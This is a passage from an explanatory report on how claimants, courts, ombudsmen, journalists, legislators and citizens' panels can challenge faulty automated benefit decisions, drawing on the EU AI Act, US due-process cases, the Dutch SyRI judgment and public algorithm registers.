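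The right's start date is unclear. The Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer manual, gave August 2, 2026 as the date the right would apply. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), kept that date for the chapter that contains Article 86, but postponed the rules that define a high-risk system to December 2, 2027 for uses such as benefits. The right has therefore formally existed since August 2026, but an agency can argue that no benefits system counts as high-risk until December 2027.

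Some claimants may have to wait longer because the Act applies to systems already in use before the high-risk rules start only if their design later changes significantly. Public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. The right is too new to have achieved much. An essay from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the right may have limited practical effect because it covers only high-risk systems and overlaps with the GDPR.

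Anyone can also complain to the national authority that supervises AI systems under Article 85 (reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*). In some countries it is not clear which authority that is. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reports that several member states had yet to appoint authorities for certain AI systems, although the deadline was August 2025.

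### Due process in the United States

US law gives people no general right to an explanation of an automated decision. Claimants rely mainly on the constitutional guarantee of due process, which stops government from taking away someone's property or liberty without fair procedures. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that welfare recipients must get adequate notice and a hearing before their payments stop. The Court was less generous in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a disability benefits case, where it told courts to weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of error and the value of extra safeguards, and the burden on the government.

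People who already receive a benefit have the clearest claim. The Supreme Court has never settled whether a first-time applicant, such as the warehouse worker, has a property interest to protect, though several appeals courts have said yes.

Courts have ruled against some automated systems on due process grounds. The cuts to home care in Idaho led to a class action on behalf of about 4,000 people. The state at first called its formula a trade secret, according to a 2017 account by Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union, whose Idaho branch brought the case. Once the lawyers had the formula, they found that the data behind it were so poor that the state had discarded about two thirds of its records when building it. A federal judge held in 2016 that the formula violated due process.

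Teachers in Houston challenged scores that a private company calculated from their pupils' test results. In 2017 a judge let their claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check scores that could get them fired. The school district settled, agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify, and paid $237,000 in legal fees.

Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to accuse tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud. The state reviewed about 22,000 of the accusations generated without human involvement and found that 93% were wrong. The state's highest court allowed claims for damages in 2022, and Michigan agreed to pay $20 million.

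These plaintiffs got a halt, a promise or money. When they also got an explanation, it was usually because a lawsuit forced the government to hand over documents. Such lawsuits require lawyers and take years, and they work much better for a group than for one person challenging a single refusal.

### Why single appeals miss a shared fault

Suppose the scoring system wrongly refuses 10,000 people because of gaps in their treatment. If 5% of them appeal and the agency has 50 appeals offices, each office sees 10 of these cases on average, while a body that collects them all sees 500.

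Suppose also that each office normally gets 400 appeals a year, 60 of them from people with treatment gaps. In most years, chance alone moves that 60 up or down by as much as 14, so an office that gets 10 more has no reason to notice. Across all 50 offices, the normal number is 3,000 and chance moves it by only about 100, so 10 more at each office, or 500 in total, would clearly stand out.

However, somebody has to record the treatment gaps. The agency's letters cite weak evidence about seated work, so the offices will file the appeals under that heading. The pool needs to include facts from each claimant's file, and preferably the score and the system version.

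Even if all 500 appeals succeed, the other 9,500 people still have no benefit, and the agency can go on correcting individual cases without changing the system. Australia's agency did this under Robodebt until two court cases helped to end the scheme.

### Who can pool the complaints

Ombudsmen are well placed to investigate because complaining to them is free and they see cases from the whole country. Many can also open an investigation without a complaint, though the UK's Parliamentary Ombudsman cannot, and people have to reach it through a member of parliament. But an ombudsman can see too little of a problem. The Dutch ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in the childcare benefits affair, fewer than 1% of those eventually counted. The Australian ombudsman accepted the departments' assurances about Robodebt, which shows why ombudsmen need to test some files independently.

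Legal aid offices sometimes pool complaints without planning to. In 2016, Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people should get, and people whose hours had dropped started calling Legal Aid of Arkansas. Its lawyer Kevin De Liban took the state to court. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that the case revealed the software mishandled cerebral palsy and didn't properly account for diabetes. Hundreds of people had probably received the wrong number of hours. None of them could have found the error from their own letter, and the nurses who assessed them could not explain the cuts.

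A judge later struck down the Arkansas rule because the state had not given the public proper notice of it. A group may therefore win on procedure even when nobody can prove exactly how the software went wrong.

Journalists can obtain data that no claimant would get. For a 2024 investigation, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* analysed records of 6,129 people whom Sweden's social insurance agency had selected for fraud checks in 2017. They found that the agency's system disproportionately picked women, people with foreign backgrounds and people on low incomes. The agency had refused to disclose how the system worked, and the reporters got the data from a separate inspectorate.

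Campaign groups can stop a system quickly by suing if the government would rather not defend it. In 2020, Foxglove and the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants challenged a British tool that sorted visa applications partly by nationality. The Home Office dropped the tool before the hearing, so the court never ruled on whether such a tool was lawful, and the case set no precedent for later challenges.

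Consumer organisations in Europe can now bring collective actions under the AI Act, as the law firm alert *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. These actions cover consumers' claims against businesses, so they will probably help people like CK more than people refused a state benefit. The Act also lets equality bodies and other public defenders of fundamental rights get documents about AI systems through the supervising authority, though this could be slow in a country without a functioning one.

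### The SyRI judgment

A group can also challenge the law that allows a system, without having to find people the system treated wrongly. Five Dutch organisations and two individuals did this with System Risk Indication (SyRI), which the government used to combine personal data from different public bodies and flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The government had run SyRI in a few cities, mostly on poorer neighbourhoods.

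The Dutch government would not disclose the risk model or indicators used in SyRI, its fraud-detection system, arguing that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. The Hague District Court (2020) therefore could not check the government's description of the system. It accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the legislation was not transparent or verifiable enough to justify the intrusion into people's lives. The court's summary, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, reports that the law breached the Convention's protection of private life.

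In an ordinary appeal, a claimant who can't see how a system works usually loses for lack of evidence. The reasoning in the SyRI case is valuable to outsiders because it counted that secrecy against the state, and this was part of why the state lost.

The government did not appeal. Privacy First, one of the organisations that sued, says that several municipalities, including Rotterdam, had already stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit. But the court struck down only one piece of legislation, not risk scoring in general. In 2024 the Dutch parliament approved a broader law on sharing data between public bodies and private partners, which critics nicknamed "Super SyRI". The judgment also did not help the families flagged by the tax authority's childcare model, which was a separate system.

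### Public registers of algorithms

A group can challenge a system only if it knows the system exists. The Netherlands opened a national algorithm register in December 2022, and the UK has published records under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard since 2022.

The Dutch and UK public registers of government AI both began with large gaps. When the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations about their AI in 2024, they reported 433 systems, only 5% of which were in the public register. In the UK, central departments have had to publish records since February 2024, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 by January 2025. Both registers have grown since, but it is hard to judge how complete they are unless someone independently counts the systems in use.

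The auditors and the committee used the registers mainly to find out what was missing. Campaigners have built their own registers. The Public Law Project, a British legal charity, launched one in 2023 with 41 tools that it had found through information requests and other research. It also obtained the government's internal fairness analysis of a system that looks for fraud in benefit advances. The Guardian reported in December 2024 that the analysis showed disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality.

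The warehouse worker would get much less from a register. She doesn't know the name of the scoring system, and an entry would not tell her whether the system had scored her claim. Agencies could fix this cheaply by printing the entry's reference number on the letter for every decision that involved the system. Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen warned in *Dutch Comfort* (2021) that city registers can encourage "ethics theater". That criticism is fair when an agency lists a parking tool but leaves out its fraud model, though an independent audit of the register would make the omission harder to hide.

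### How legislators could question an agency's record

Legislators can demand records that claimants and journalists cannot, but they rarely have time to read them. Caputo argues that AI could let Congress, courts and the public question large agency records at much lower cost. He thinks current tools for searching, summarising and classifying documents would be enough to start, if someone tests them for each field. Overseers could then examine an agency's evidence and assumptions instead of only checking that records exist.

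A committee reviewing the proposed rule that a six-month gap in treatment counts against a claimant could ask a model to find every comment that cites a statute and put the agency's reply beside it. The comments from the 12 legal aid lawyers would appear next to a paragraph about affordability, and a staff lawyer could see at once that the agency had not answered them. The committee could also ask for the evidence for choosing six months, or for every claim in the minister's testimony that conflicts with an internal briefing.

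Each result has to link to the original passage so that staff can check it. A claim that something is missing takes more work to check than a quotation. If the model reports that the agency never replied to an objection, staff have to search the record themselves, at least for the most important objections. They should also add a few invented objections to a copy of the record and see whether the model finds them.

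None of this works without access to information about the systems governments use. New York's city council set up a task force on automated decisions in 2018, but task force members complained that the city would not give them a list of the systems it used, a problem that a better AI model could not have solved. Their 2019 report contained mostly general recommendations.

A committee would need the full record in searchable form, the internal advice that led to it, logs of system versions, and permission to run test cases. It would also need people to do this work, probably at least a lawyer who knows the programme, a statistician and someone who can operate the software. The agency should not choose these people or control their budget.

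Congress had a body of this kind, the Office of Technology Assessment, but stopped funding it in 1995. The Government Accountability Office has had a science and technology team since 2019, and a shared unit there could cost less than separate staff for each committee. Smaller legislatures might have to share staff with an audit office.

Congress may need such a unit more since June 2026, when the Supreme Court overruled the 1935 precedent that let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from being fired by the president. Caputo thinks the decision makes it easier to say who is responsible for an agency. But an agency head whom the president can fire at will has less reason to give Congress an inconvenient account of the evidence.

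### Citizens' panels

Some questions about government AI don't have an expert answer, such as how much worse it is to deny benefits to a disabled person who qualifies than to pay someone who doesn't. A citizens' panel asks people chosen roughly at random to judge such questions, after giving them time with witnesses and evidence.

In 2019 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, took part in two such juries, each with 18 people, in Coventry and Manchester. The jurors compared AI systems that could explain their decisions with more accurate ones that could not. They generally preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients, but gave more weight to explanation in recruitment and criminal justice. The regulator drew on their views in its 2020 guidance on explaining AI decisions, under which the right explanation depends on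 context.

That is real influence over guidance, but not over whether an agency could use a particular system. In 2024, during its presidency of the EU Council, Belgium asked 60 randomly selected citizens for their views on AI. Their recommendations were broad, so it is hard to trace any later decision to them.

Evidence from other policy areas suggests that officials pick the proposals they like. Joan Font and colleagues followed 571 proposals from local participation exercises in Spain for *Cherry-picking participation* (2018). Proposals were less likely to survive if they cost more, challenged existing policy or lacked support inside the municipality. A panel's proposal to stop a popular fraud detection system would face the same obstacles, except perhaps cost.

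An agency could give a panel of randomly selected people more influence by asking it a narrow question before signing a contract for an AI system. "Should the system be able to recommend refusal, or only approval?" is easier to act on than a request for views on trustworthy AI. Panel members can't be expected to find faults in a model, but they can say which kinds of mistakes they would rather accept. The agency should have to publish a reply to each of the panel's recommendations, and the legislature could hold a hearing if the agency rejects one.

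### People who never complain

Nearly all these checks favour people with time, money or help. In a 2017 report, the Government Accountability Office found that judges approved disability claimants who had a representative at nearly three times the rate of those without one. This may be partly because representatives choose stronger cases. But many claimants would struggle to write the five questions at the start of this section, let alone pursue them for five years.

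When appeals are pooled, a fault that mainly affects people without help can easily go unnoticed. Suppose half of the 10,000 wrongly refused claimants have someone to help them. If 9% of that half appeal and only 1% of the other half do, the pool still contains 500 appeals, but 450 of them come from people with help.

Chatbots may narrow the gap by explaining refusal letters in plain language and drafting replies in minutes, although they may invent legal citations. If everyone uses them, agencies will receive far more requests, which could bring back the delays that hurt people without savings most.

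A better remedy is to look for faulty decisions without waiting for each person to complain. Once 500 appeals reveal the fault, a court or legislature could make the agency reopen every refusal that involved a treatment gap, including the 9,500 that nobody appealed. The agency would need records good enough to identify those cases. Random checks of refused claims would also catch faults that affect people who never appeal, and ombudsmen could visit places where complaints are suspiciously rare.

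### Overseers with the same blind spots

Legislators and legal aid groups may also use the same few models as the agencies they question, and could then make the same mistakes. If an agency's summary omits an objection, a legislative committee's summary could omit it too, and the committee would probably be reassured that the two agree.

Buying from another supplier helps less than it seems to, because models from different companies often make the same errors. It would be safer for the committee's staff to also read a few hundred comments chosen at random, or run an ordinary text search for every reference to a statute. The search would find only objections that cite the law in a recognisable way, but it would find those even if few people had raised them.

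The people affected by a decision can also check it independently. Each of the 12 lawyers knows what she wrote and can see whether the agency answered it. The warehouse worker knows why her file shows nine months without a doctor's visit, and the reason may not be written down anywhere a model could read. A committee that heard from a few people like her before questioning the agency would have a better idea of what to look for.
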